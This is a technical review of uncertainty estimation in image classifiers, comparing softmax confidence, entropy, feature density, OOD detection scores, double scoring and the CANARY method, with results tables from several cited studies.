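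The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model can observe. Fakour and colleagues describe two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate when a second is added. The second measurement lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also creates regions with no training examples, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people often mistake softmax output for the model's confidence. Training produces one function that fits the data, although many others might fit equally well. These functions largely agree near the training examples but can differ further away, and a softmax probability computed from one of them doesn't reflect those differences. Hein and colleagues later proved that a widely used kind of network can produce confidence close to 100% far from its training data.

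Suppose that, on an input far from the training data, a trained two-class network's top logit exceeds the other by a margin of 6, which gives a confidence of 0.998. Suppose also that three functions fit the training data equally well and give that class margins of 14, 6 and −2. The average margin is still 6, but the average probability for that class is only 0.71.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated this with a small digit classifier and twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. They ran the network 100 times on each image with Monte Carlo dropout. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the two images classified as 5, the softmax output varied between runs across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They suggest that the system ask a person to label such an image.

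Gal and Ghahramani's example of one rotating digit illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. Their remedy, averaging predictions over repeated runs with dropout, has not reliably improved error detection, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results showed. Gal and Ghahramani can still be right that a softmax probability leaves out part of the uncertainty, even if their way of restoring it does not rank errors better.

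### Why entropy confuses the two

An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, offers a way to pull the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If $p_m$ is the softmax output of network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average output of all $M$ networks, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks estimates the aleatoric part, and $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree and estimates the epistemic part. The following invented case has two networks and two classes:

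| Input | First network's probability for class A | Second network's probability for class A | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The averaged output is the same for both inputs, so its entropy does not distinguish them. A single network does worse, because each network is 99% confident in its answer for the unfamiliar input, even though the networks give opposite answers.

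Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Suppose an ensemble disagrees more about one input than another, and the gap in disagreement is larger than any gap in total entropy. The networks' average entropy is total entropy minus disagreement, so it must be lower for the input with more disagreement. At least one network therefore has lower entropy on that input than on the other. Someone who trains only one network cannot know in advance whether it will behave this way.

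To show the confusion, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the usual clear ones. In a network trained on it, softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. For pictures of clothing, which were out-of-distribution (OOD), entropy took values across the whole range. They also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class to measure feature density, which is how common an input's features are among the training examples. In a suitably constrained network, density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from ambiguous ones.

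The difference affected active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. Starting from 20 labelled digits, Mukhoti and colleagues repeatedly added the five most uncertain examples and retrained the network. When all the available digits were clear, the network reached 90% accuracy after 245 labels using softmax entropy to measure uncertainty, and after 160 using feature density. When there were 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, accuracy peaked at 50% with softmax entropy but reached 70% with feature density after 240 labels. Selecting for high entropy had favoured ambiguous digits, which are uninformative for training.

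On standard OOD tests the gap was much smaller. The table gives AUROC for telling in-distribution from OOD inputs, in percent:

| Training data | OOD inputs | Softmax entropy | Energy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.1 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet, with ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.4 |

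The energy column is relevant to the sum-to-one argument because energy scores restore the level of the logits. Doing so made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. It helped somewhat on ImageNet-O, where softmax entropy was no better than chance, but that dataset consists of images of unfamiliar classes selected because a network had confidently assigned them to familiar ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues explain why softmax entropy does well on the standard tests. If one kind of uncertainty is known to be low, entropy is a good measure of the other. Curated datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so high entropy there often signals an unfamiliar input. In a deployed system that receives many ambiguous inputs, high entropy would no longer be a reliable sign of unfamiliarity.

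Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty may do little harm in a system that only has to decide whether to abstain, since an ambiguous digit and a picture of a shoe are both good reasons to do so. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty in its version of Mukhoti and colleagues' method, but uses softmax entropy alone for abstention. Low entropy on an unfamiliar input is a more serious problem for abstention, because the system then answers confidently and wrongly.

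### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the criticism to almost every score computed from an ordinary classifier. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*. They distinguish label uncertainty, about which known class is correct, from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, about whether the input comes from a different source. Softmax confidence, entropy, energy and the largest logit all depend on how the classifier chooses between known labels. Using them to detect OOD inputs assumes that the two uncertainties rise and fall together.

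In-distribution inputs can have high label uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to identify such photographs and found that networks made much less certain predictions on them than on other ImageNet images. The AUROC of the scores fell to around 0.6 for distinguishing these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

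Out-of-distribution inputs can also have low label uncertainty. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as random guessing. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidences for the dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

Li, Lu and colleagues measured how often 14 ImageNet classifiers give high confidence to out-of-distribution (OOD) images, using three OOD datasets. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 95% of ImageNet test images scored above it. On average, 66.5% of the OOD images also scored above it. For the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the figure was still 45% to 56%, depending on the dataset.

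These figures depend on a very permissive threshold, which accepts 95% of ImageNet images. A classifier that gets 25% of the images wrong must get at least 21% of the accepted ones wrong, even if it rejects only errors. Far fewer OOD images would pass a threshold strict enough for Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2% error target, though Li, Lu and colleagues' average does not show how many.

They found a similar pattern in text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, more than 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions were classified as in-distribution. But that dataset uses the same three labels, so many of those confident answers may have been correct. The result is therefore good evidence that confidence doesn't identify where a text came from, but much weaker evidence that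 it doesn't signal errors.

### Features that cannot separate the inputs

A natural response is to look at the final-layer features instead of the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $\phi(x)$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for how the features usually vary together:

$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

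Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the features it computed for images of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Nothing in training required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because that would not have helped it classify airplanes, cats and trucks. Softmax confidence has the same limitation. The network computes its logits from the features, so a dog with the same features as a cat gets the same confidence.

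To estimate how much information the features contain, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate in-distribution from OOD inputs. It learns from labelled features of both kinds, which ordinary detectors don't have. On difficult datasets the oracle still made mistakes on new examples, and they treat this error (1 minus its AUROC) as irreducible for any score based on the features.

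That limit is strict when two inputs have the same features. It is less certain for the measured error, because the oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. Still, the best of six standard scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

Much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the OOD inputs. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

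### Ensembles, outliers and scale

Popular remedies such as ensembles try to measure epistemic uncertainty, but with enough in-distribution data that uncertainty should shrink towards zero, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this by placing a probability distribution over the last-layer weights of a network that classified images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

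The experiment probably makes ensembles look weaker than they are, because only the last layer could vary and a large dataset leaves little uncertainty about that layer's weights. Whole networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, and training on more familiar data may not remove that disagreement. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks raised the AUROC on house numbers from 94.4% to 97.7%. But networks don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and they may all classify a dog as a cat if none has learned to tell the two apart.

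Outlier exposure adds OOD examples to training and rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly across the classes on those examples. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes under changed conditions, which suggests that training a network to be uncertain about unusual images can make it worse at recognising familiar objects in them.

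Adding a class for "anything else" had similar limits. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger networks and more varied pretraining helped. Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs by softmax confidence. Some of the best results came from models whose pretraining data included the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar. Even for the largest vision transformer, the oracle's remaining error was above 5% on images of classes outside ImageNet.

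### What survives the replies

Li, Lu and colleagues concede that softmax confidence is simple, popular and "still highly competitive" on benchmarks, often matching more sophisticated scores. This suggests that switching to another score from the same classifier would not solve the problem. In their tests, entropy, energy and the largest logit also let through more than 60% of OOD images on average. But matching the alternatives does not make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar input any safer. Even when its average results are good, softmax confidence still measures uncertainty about the label rather than about whether the input is OOD.

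Researchers who study failure detection object more fundamentally that OOD detection may itself be the wrong goal. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to judge predictions instead of inputs, partly because what counts as an outlier is highly subjective when familiar classes change in appearance. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two problems with a monitor that checks only the source of the input. The monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly, which makes the system less useful, and accepts mistakes on familiar inputs, which makes the system less safe.

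The best rules for the two tasks differ mathematically, as *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) shows. To avoid errors on familiar inputs, a system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is low. To detect OOD inputs, it should reject when the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

is low, meaning that the input is relatively more likely under the other source. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should fail the first test and pass the second. Training a network to separate the sources can therefore make it worse at finding its own errors, because it pushes the confidences of correct and misclassified inputs closer together. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also reports that OOD detection methods are poorly suited to failure detection.

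This reply rebuts part of Li, Lu and colleagues' case. If a network has low confidence because a photograph shows several objects, that is a reasonable warning that its answer may not match the label. The photograph is evidence against using confidence only if the aim is to identify the photograph's source. Likewise, sentence pairs from a new source that BART classifies correctly are evidence against confidence only if the aim is to identify their source.

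The reply does not help with the dogs that the network confidently called trucks. Those predictions are wrong whether the user cares about errors or about sources. If every OOD input belongs to a new class, the chance that a prediction $\hat y$ is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = P(\text{in} \mid x)\; P(\hat y \mid x, \text{in})$$

Softmax confidence can at best estimate the chance of being correct given that the input is in-distribution. If that chance is 0.95 but only one in five inputs like this one is in-distribution, the prediction has a 19% chance of being correct. The guarantees for selective classification assume that all inputs come from the training source, because the chance of being in-distribution is then 1 and can be ignored. Without that assumption, a user who only wants to avoid errors still needs to estimate whether the input belongs to a known class.

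## The case for pairing confidence with a second score

Advocates of a second score accept much of both earlier arguments. They conclude that a system should keep using confidence to find errors on familiar inputs and add another score, usually a measure of how unusual the input is. How much this helps depends on what information the second score adds to confidence, and on whether anyone can tune the two scores together without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

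### Repairs that made error detection worse

Part of the motivation comes from attempts to improve confidence itself. In 2022 Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested training methods that reduce overconfidence. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing sets the training target for the right class slightly below 1. These methods usually improve calibration, but they made errors harder to find. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs:

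| Training | AUROC, correct against wrong | AURC | Errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 0.010 | 45% |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 0.015 | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 0.025 | 45% |

At the lenient threshold in the last column, label smoothing let through no more errors than standard training, and mixup let through slightly fewer. Most of label smoothing's nine-point drop in AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, meaning that more errors ranked among the most confident predictions.

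According to Zhu and colleagues, the conflict arises because a classifier can be well calibrated, like the stock-market one, without giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. Mixup and label smoothing lower confidence for correct predictions and errors alike. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but many correct predictions end up with confidence as low as that of the errors.

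The size of the effect varied a lot, and on ImageNet label smoothing lowered the AUROC only from 85.9% to 85.1%. Calibration and error ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to reach flat minima, settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC to 93.8% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1 percentage points to 0.5.

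*Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, published two years later by the same researchers, reported a similar conflict for methods that detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 84.9%. On the same network, the largest logit (MaxLogit) reached 77.7%, energy 76.8%, and ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, 69.0%. The gaps were smaller with a more accurate network, where confidence reached 88.5% and energy 85.1%.

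The explanation depends on the two rejection rules described earlier, one based on the probability of the likeliest class and the other on how common an input is in each source. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* illustrates the difference with two bell curves. As a numerical example, suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes centre on −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At 0 the classes are equally likely, so the best possible confidence is 0.5. At 4 the right-hand class is almost certain, but inputs near 4 are only half as common as inputs near 0. A score based on how common an input is would therefore reject the prediction at 4 before the one at 0.

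At 8, confidence is even higher, but the known classes almost never produce such an input. If OOD inputs appear there, a confidence threshold will accept them and a density threshold will reject them. Each score could therefore prevent some of the other's mistakes.

### Whether one number could be enough

In principle, one score can both reject unfamiliar inputs and catch ordinary mistakes. Li and colleagues claim that it cannot, which fairly describes existing scores. Ranking predictions by the probability that they are correct would be ideal for avoiding errors, and that probability is a single number. To get it, a system needs to estimate the probability that the input is in-distribution and the probability that the prediction is correct given that it is, then multiply the two.

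Multiplying the two estimates can work better than applying a threshold to each. Suppose a system requires at least 0.75 on both. It accepts an input with estimates of 0.76 and 0.76, whose prediction has a 58% chance of being correct, but rejects one with 0.99 and 0.74, whose prediction has a 73% chance. However, scores such as energy or distance are not probabilities, so multiplying them by confidence may rank inputs poorly. Separate thresholds don't require a common scale.

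SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis introduced in 2022, combines the two scores into one number by adjusting a softmax score with a measure of the features that doesn't depend on the predicted class. Shin and Kim describe two versions. One uses the sum of the absolute values of the final-layer features, which is often smaller for unfamiliar inputs. The other uses the size of the part of the features that lies outside their main directions of variation, which is often larger for unfamiliar inputs. An unusual value of either measure can therefore lower the rank of a prediction that would be accepted on confidence alone.

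Li and colleagues tested SIRC on mixtures of in-distribution and OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the first version lowered the AURC from 0.203 to 0.199 for near OOD images and from 0.368 to 0.355 for far ones. On ImageNet, it made both slightly worse, raising the AURC from 0.241 to 0.245 for near OOD and from 0.098 to 0.102 for far OOD.

### Accepting only what passes two thresholds

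The method that Li and colleagues propose, double scoring, keeps the scores separate. A system accepts a prediction only if

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

The first score should be high for inputs from the training source, and the second for correct predictions. The second score is softmax confidence in most of the experiments.

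In the invented two-bin table, the high-confidence bin held 855 correct predictions, 15 misclassified inputs and 40 OOD inputs. Suppose a threshold on a second score rejects 30 of those OOD inputs and 10 of the correct predictions. The system then accepts 870 predictions, of which 25 are failures, so selective risk falls from 6.0% to 2.9%. Coverage of in-distribution inputs falls only from 87% to 86%.

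Knowing which threshold an input failed could also help whoever handles rejected inputs. Confidence hardly distinguished misclassified from OOD inputs in that table (AUROC 0.55), so low confidence alone would not show whether an input was ambiguous or unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues evaluate such systems with two measures. The first, DS-F1, uses the F1 score, which balances precision and recall. Precision here is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Recall is the number of correct accepted predictions divided by the number of all in-distribution inputs, including those the network misclassified. If $A$ is the number of accepted inputs, $C$ the number of those with correct predictions and $N$ the number of in-distribution inputs, then

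$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2C}{A+N}$$

In the example, F1 rises from 0.895 to 0.904 when the system adds the second threshold. The maximum F1 depends on the network's accuracy. A network that is 77% accurate cannot get above 0.87 even with perfect scores, because it gets the other 23% of inputs wrong. DS-F1 therefore combines the quality of the classifier with the quality of its warnings when used to compare two networks, much as AURC does.

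The second measure, DS-AURC, extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. With one score, each coverage $u$ corresponds to one threshold and one selective risk. With two scores, many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, because a system can loosen one while tightening the other. DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage and averages those risks:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{coverage}\,=\,u} \text{SR}(\tau_{\text{OOD}}, \tau_{\text{ID}})\, du$$

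Here SR is selective risk, and Li and colleagues count it and coverage in the way described earlier. Lower values are better.

### A network that wins one test and loses another

To illustrate why joint measures are useful, Li and colleagues compare two CIFAR-100 networks, one with standard training and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. CutMix raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 77.8%. It was also better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits using KL matching, a score that compares the softmax probabilities with a typical pattern for each class. But it was worse at ranking errors on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 0.069 against 0.062. A developer using separate tests would not know which network to choose, but standard training scores better on both joint measures.

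The conflict is uncertain because the AURC for CutMix had a standard deviation of 0.007 across the three training runs, about as large as the gap between the networks.

A joint measure evaluates a network together with a particular pair of scores, so changing the second score can also reverse the ranking of networks. Averaged over the far OOD datasets, standard training has a better (lower) DS-AURC than CutMix when the second score is KL matching (0.351 against 0.391), but CutMix does better with a nearest-neighbour score (0.312 against 0.335).

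### What the second score adds

The next table gives results for the network with standard training on CIFAR-100. The "alone" columns show AURC when every decision uses one score, and the "paired" columns show DS-AURC when the other threshold is applied to confidence.

| Score | What it measures | Near OOD, alone | Near OOD, paired | Far OOD, alone | Far OOD, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largest softmax probability | 0.203 | | 0.368 | |
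| Energy | Overall level of the logits | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| MaxLogit | Largest logit | 0.204 | 0.198 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average | 0.340 | 0.202 | 0.465 | 0.355 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training examples | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.347 | 0.335 |

Compared with confidence alone, the best pairing lowered the area by about 3% for near OOD and 15% for far OOD. The 15% reduction came from pairing confidence with a score based on correlations between activations. On far OOD, that score was the worst when used alone (0.549) but the best when paired with confidence (0.313). On ImageNet, pairing confidence with Mahalanobis distance worked best, reducing the area by 6% for near OOD and 21% for far OOD.

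How well a score performs alone is a poor guide to how much it helps when paired with confidence. Energy was better than confidence on far OOD inputs, but adding confidence to it reduced the area by only about 1%. Both come from the logits, so they may overlap a good deal. Mahalanobis distance was poor at ordering a CIFAR-100 network's errors, yet it caught some OOD inputs that confidence accepted.

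Confidence was much harder to replace as the score for judging whether in-distribution predictions were correct. When Li and colleagues used ViM, which combines feature and logit information, for this purpose, the DS-AURC was at least 0.67 regardless of the second score. This supports continuing to use confidence to find ordinary errors.

The small gains on near OOD inputs weaken the case for pairing confidence with a second score. Li and colleagues suggest that existing scores miss the fine differences between similar classes. An animal classifier is likely to receive unfamiliar animals that resemble known ones, probably more often than handwritten digits. The benefit is even smaller at the best pair of thresholds. On CIFAR-100, the best DS-F1 for near OOD was 67.7% with a second score and 67.4% with confidence alone.

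### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Li and colleagues prove that double scoring can never do worse than single scoring on their measures. When a system sets the OOD threshold so low that every input passes, it uses confidence alone. The search over pairs of thresholds includes this case, so its best result must be at least as good as the best result with confidence alone.

But the search uses the evaluation data, including the labels that show which predictions were wrong and which inputs were OOD. A deployed system doesn't have those labels. The guarantee would hold even if the second score were random noise, because the search could ignore the noise or fit a chance pattern in it. DS-AURC leaves more room for chance because it can use a different pair at every coverage.

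One row of the results pairs confidence with itself. This adds no information, yet the area fell from 0.2026 to 0.2024 for near OOD and from 0.3681 to 0.3676 for far OOD, probably because the calculation groups similar coverages together and keeps the lowest risk in each group. The 15% gain on far OOD inputs is much larger and very unlikely to be luck. But the search can gain almost nothing from a duplicate score, so this row doesn't show how much it could gain from a noisy, unrelated one.

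For this reason, the finding that double scoring did at least as well in every comparison is weak evidence for it. Better evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on one mixture and applied them to another. They used CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 to set the thresholds, then tested on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the logits. The table gives F1 in percent:

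| Rule | Thresholds from the validation mixture | Thresholds from the test mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Double scoring still beat both single scores when the thresholds did not come from the test data, but by less. Its lead over confidence fell from 4.7 points to 1.6, and its lead over ReAct, the better single score, fell from 1.6 points to 1.1. These results cover one network and one choice of second score and have no error bars, so a lead of about one point may not be reliable.

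Choosing the right thresholds mattered more than adding a second score. Double scoring lost 5.9 points because its thresholds came from a different mixture, and either single score with the right threshold would have beaten it. The best confidence threshold was 0.93 in the validation mixture and 0.37 in the test mixture. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't predict such a change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds set on validation data may fail when the inputs change, and suggest using generated images to prepare for more kinds of change.

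Better training may help more than a second score. Li and colleagues also developed SURE+, a training recipe that blends and distorts images, optimizes for flat minima and averages the weights over the course of training. With confidence as the only score, SURE+ reduced the area from 0.202 to 0.173 for near OOD and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far OOD. On the network with standard training, no second score did as well as SURE+ for near OOD, and the best one only matched it for far OOD. Some of the improvement comes from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. A developer who can't retrain the network would still need a second score.

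### Looking where confidence does not change

Shin and Kim ask what kind of second score would add information beyond confidence, focusing on errors on known classes whose appearance has changed. Their method, CANARY, needs no retraining and no OOD examples for tuning.

The argument for a second score starts from the fact that, at any given input, softmax confidence rises fastest along one direction in feature space. A small step at right angles to that direction leaves confidence almost unchanged. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 final-layer features, so confidence is locally insensitive to 767 of 768 independent directions. With two classes, this would hold for steps of any size, because confidence would depend only on the difference between two logits.

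Reducing the logits to one number discards information. The last layer need not discard any, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the 1,000 logits can preserve everything in the layer's 768 input features.

The figure of 767 is weaker evidence against confidence than it seems, because any smooth score that produces one number has the same property, including CANARY's combined score. Shin and Kim conclude only that a useful second score must vary in directions that confidence ignores. Many of those directions may have nothing to do with errors, so finding the useful ones takes experiments.

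CANARY builds its second score from training images that the network classified correctly:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of these images vary most (their principal components), and remove them. What remains is the residual, $r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x) - \mu)$, where $V$ holds the 512 directions and $\mu$ is the average feature vector. For ViT-B/16, 256 dimensions remain.
2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
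3. Convert this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using correctly classified validation images for comparison. Call the results $s_r$ and $s_m$. High values mean a typical residual and high confidence.
4. Combine them as $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, choosing the weight $w$ that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

The weight on confidence determines how much an unusual residual can lower a confident prediction's score. Suppose input A is at the 50th percentile on both measures, while input B is at the 60th percentile for confidence and the 5th for its residual. With a weight of 0.95, B ranks higher, scoring −0.64 to A's −0.69. With a weight of 0.70, B's score drops to −1.26 while A's stays the same, so A ranks higher.

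### Why the predicted class matters

Shin and Kim arrived at this design by varying one choice at a time. A residual score used alone had an AUROC 5.6 points higher when it compared an input with its predicted class than when it compared the input with the whole training set. When the score was combined with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They infer that confidence already contains most of the information about how well the classes are separated, so a second score that measures separation adds little.

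On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, the comparison with the predicted class still improved on confidence for every network tested. Comparing with the whole training set helped less, and made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16.

Measuring distance to neighbours avoids assuming a particular distribution for the data. The residuals of ViT-B/16 were roughly Gaussian, but those of several other networks had many more extreme values. A Gaussian with a separate covariance for each class worked well for ViT-B/16 but poorly for those other networks. The neighbour distance was the best or close to the best in both cases.

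Removing the principal components mattered less than one would expect from the argument for it. Shin and Kim varied the number removed from none to 90% of the feature dimensions, and the combined AUROC changed by no more than 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, where CANARY's gain was relatively large, removing none instead of 512 made a difference of less than 0.001. Most of the benefit there must therefore come from comparing an input with its neighbours in the predicted class, rather than from removing the components.

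### How large the gains are

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores on five ImageNet networks. Each network faced 77 test sets: 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives AUROC for telling correct from wrong predictions, averaged over the 77 sets:

| Network | Weight on confidence | Confidence | SIRC, residual version | CANARY |
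|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 |

The gains are small. Out of 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction from ViT-B/16, on average 8,537 would be ordered correctly with confidence and 8,545 with CANARY. For EfficientNet-B4, the numbers are 8,318 and 8,406. The difference is unlikely to change how anyone uses ViT-B/16, but it might matter for EfficientNet-B4 if errors have serious consequences.

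Shin and Kim stress the consistency of CANARY's gains more than their size. Across 385 pairs of a network and a test set, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its worst drop in AUROC was 0.0002. SIRC's residual version matched or improved on confidence in 215 pairs by AUROC, and its worst drop was 0.039.

The count of 382 successes in 385 cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. A cell counts as a success however small the improvement. With a weight of 0.95 on confidence, the combined ranking cannot differ much from the original, so large losses were unlikely. Of the 385 cells, 375 come from the corruption tests, which apply different distortions to the same ImageNet validation photographs. The weight and the percentiles also come from those photographs, though tuning a single weight probably gave CANARY little unfair advantage.

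The results on other images are therefore more informative. The AUROC for EfficientNet-B4 rose from 0.813 to 0.841 on ImageNet-R and from 0.802 to 0.820 on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects. For ViT-B/16, the AUROC on ObjectNet stayed at 0.822.

CANARY generally helped networks more when their confidence ranked errors worse on ordinary validation images. To check whether architecture explained this pattern, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the last stage of training. The version whose confidence ranked errors better gained 0.08 points from CANARY, and the other gained 0.42. A developer could therefore check how well confidence ranks validation errors to estimate whether a second score is worth adding. However, the evidence comes from nine ImageNet networks, and Shin and Kim have no mathematical derivation for the pattern.

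CANARY adds little enough storage and computing time that even a modest gain may be worthwhile. For ViT-B/16, it stores about 0.6 gigabytes of training residuals and adds around 50 microseconds to a single prediction. But it requires access to the training images and the network's features, which someone using a model through a remote service may not have.

### Why features alone fell behind

Most scores based only on features did much worse than confidence in these tests. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.42 and the nearest-neighbour score had 0.49, so neither was better than chance at finding errors. On EfficientNet-B4 they reached 0.78 and 0.68, below confidence at 0.83. Energy and MaxLogit also did worse than confidence on all five networks. Researchers designed most of these scores to detect OOD inputs, so the results fit the conflict that *Revisiting Confidence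 Estimation* describes.

A score called fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC there was 0.856, compared with 0.829 for CANARY and 0.827 for confidence. It also had the best average on corrupted CIFAR-100 images for both networks tested on that dataset. But across the ImageNet cells, its AUROC fell below that of confidence by as much as 0.066. fDBD might therefore suit inputs known to be mostly drawings, but confidence or CANARY would be safer for a mixture.

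How scores are combined can matter as much as the scores themselves. Kernel PCA, an OOD method, measures how badly a set of typical patterns reconstructs an input's features, then multiplies a logit-based score by a factor that shrinks as this reconstruction error grows. When Shin and Kim applied this rule to softmax confidence, the AUROC fell by 5.6 to 10.6 points on four networks. With CANARY's weighted combination, the reconstruction error did much less harm but still lowered the AUROC in six of eight cases. Adding a distance score to confidence and entropy also made the ranking worse in Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment.

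### Errors that look typical of the wrong class

CANARY cannot detect a wrong prediction when the input's features are typical of the class the network chose. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky with high confidence, and its features lie among those of the husky photographs from training. Both percentiles will be high, so the combined score will be high however the two are weighted.

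Shin and Kim argue that such cases are only part of the problem, since many difficult photographs in ImageNet-A do have unusual residuals. Even so, CANARY raised the AUROC there only from 0.684 to 0.687 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.624 to 0.640 for EfficientNet-B4, so most of the difficulty in ranking those errors remained.

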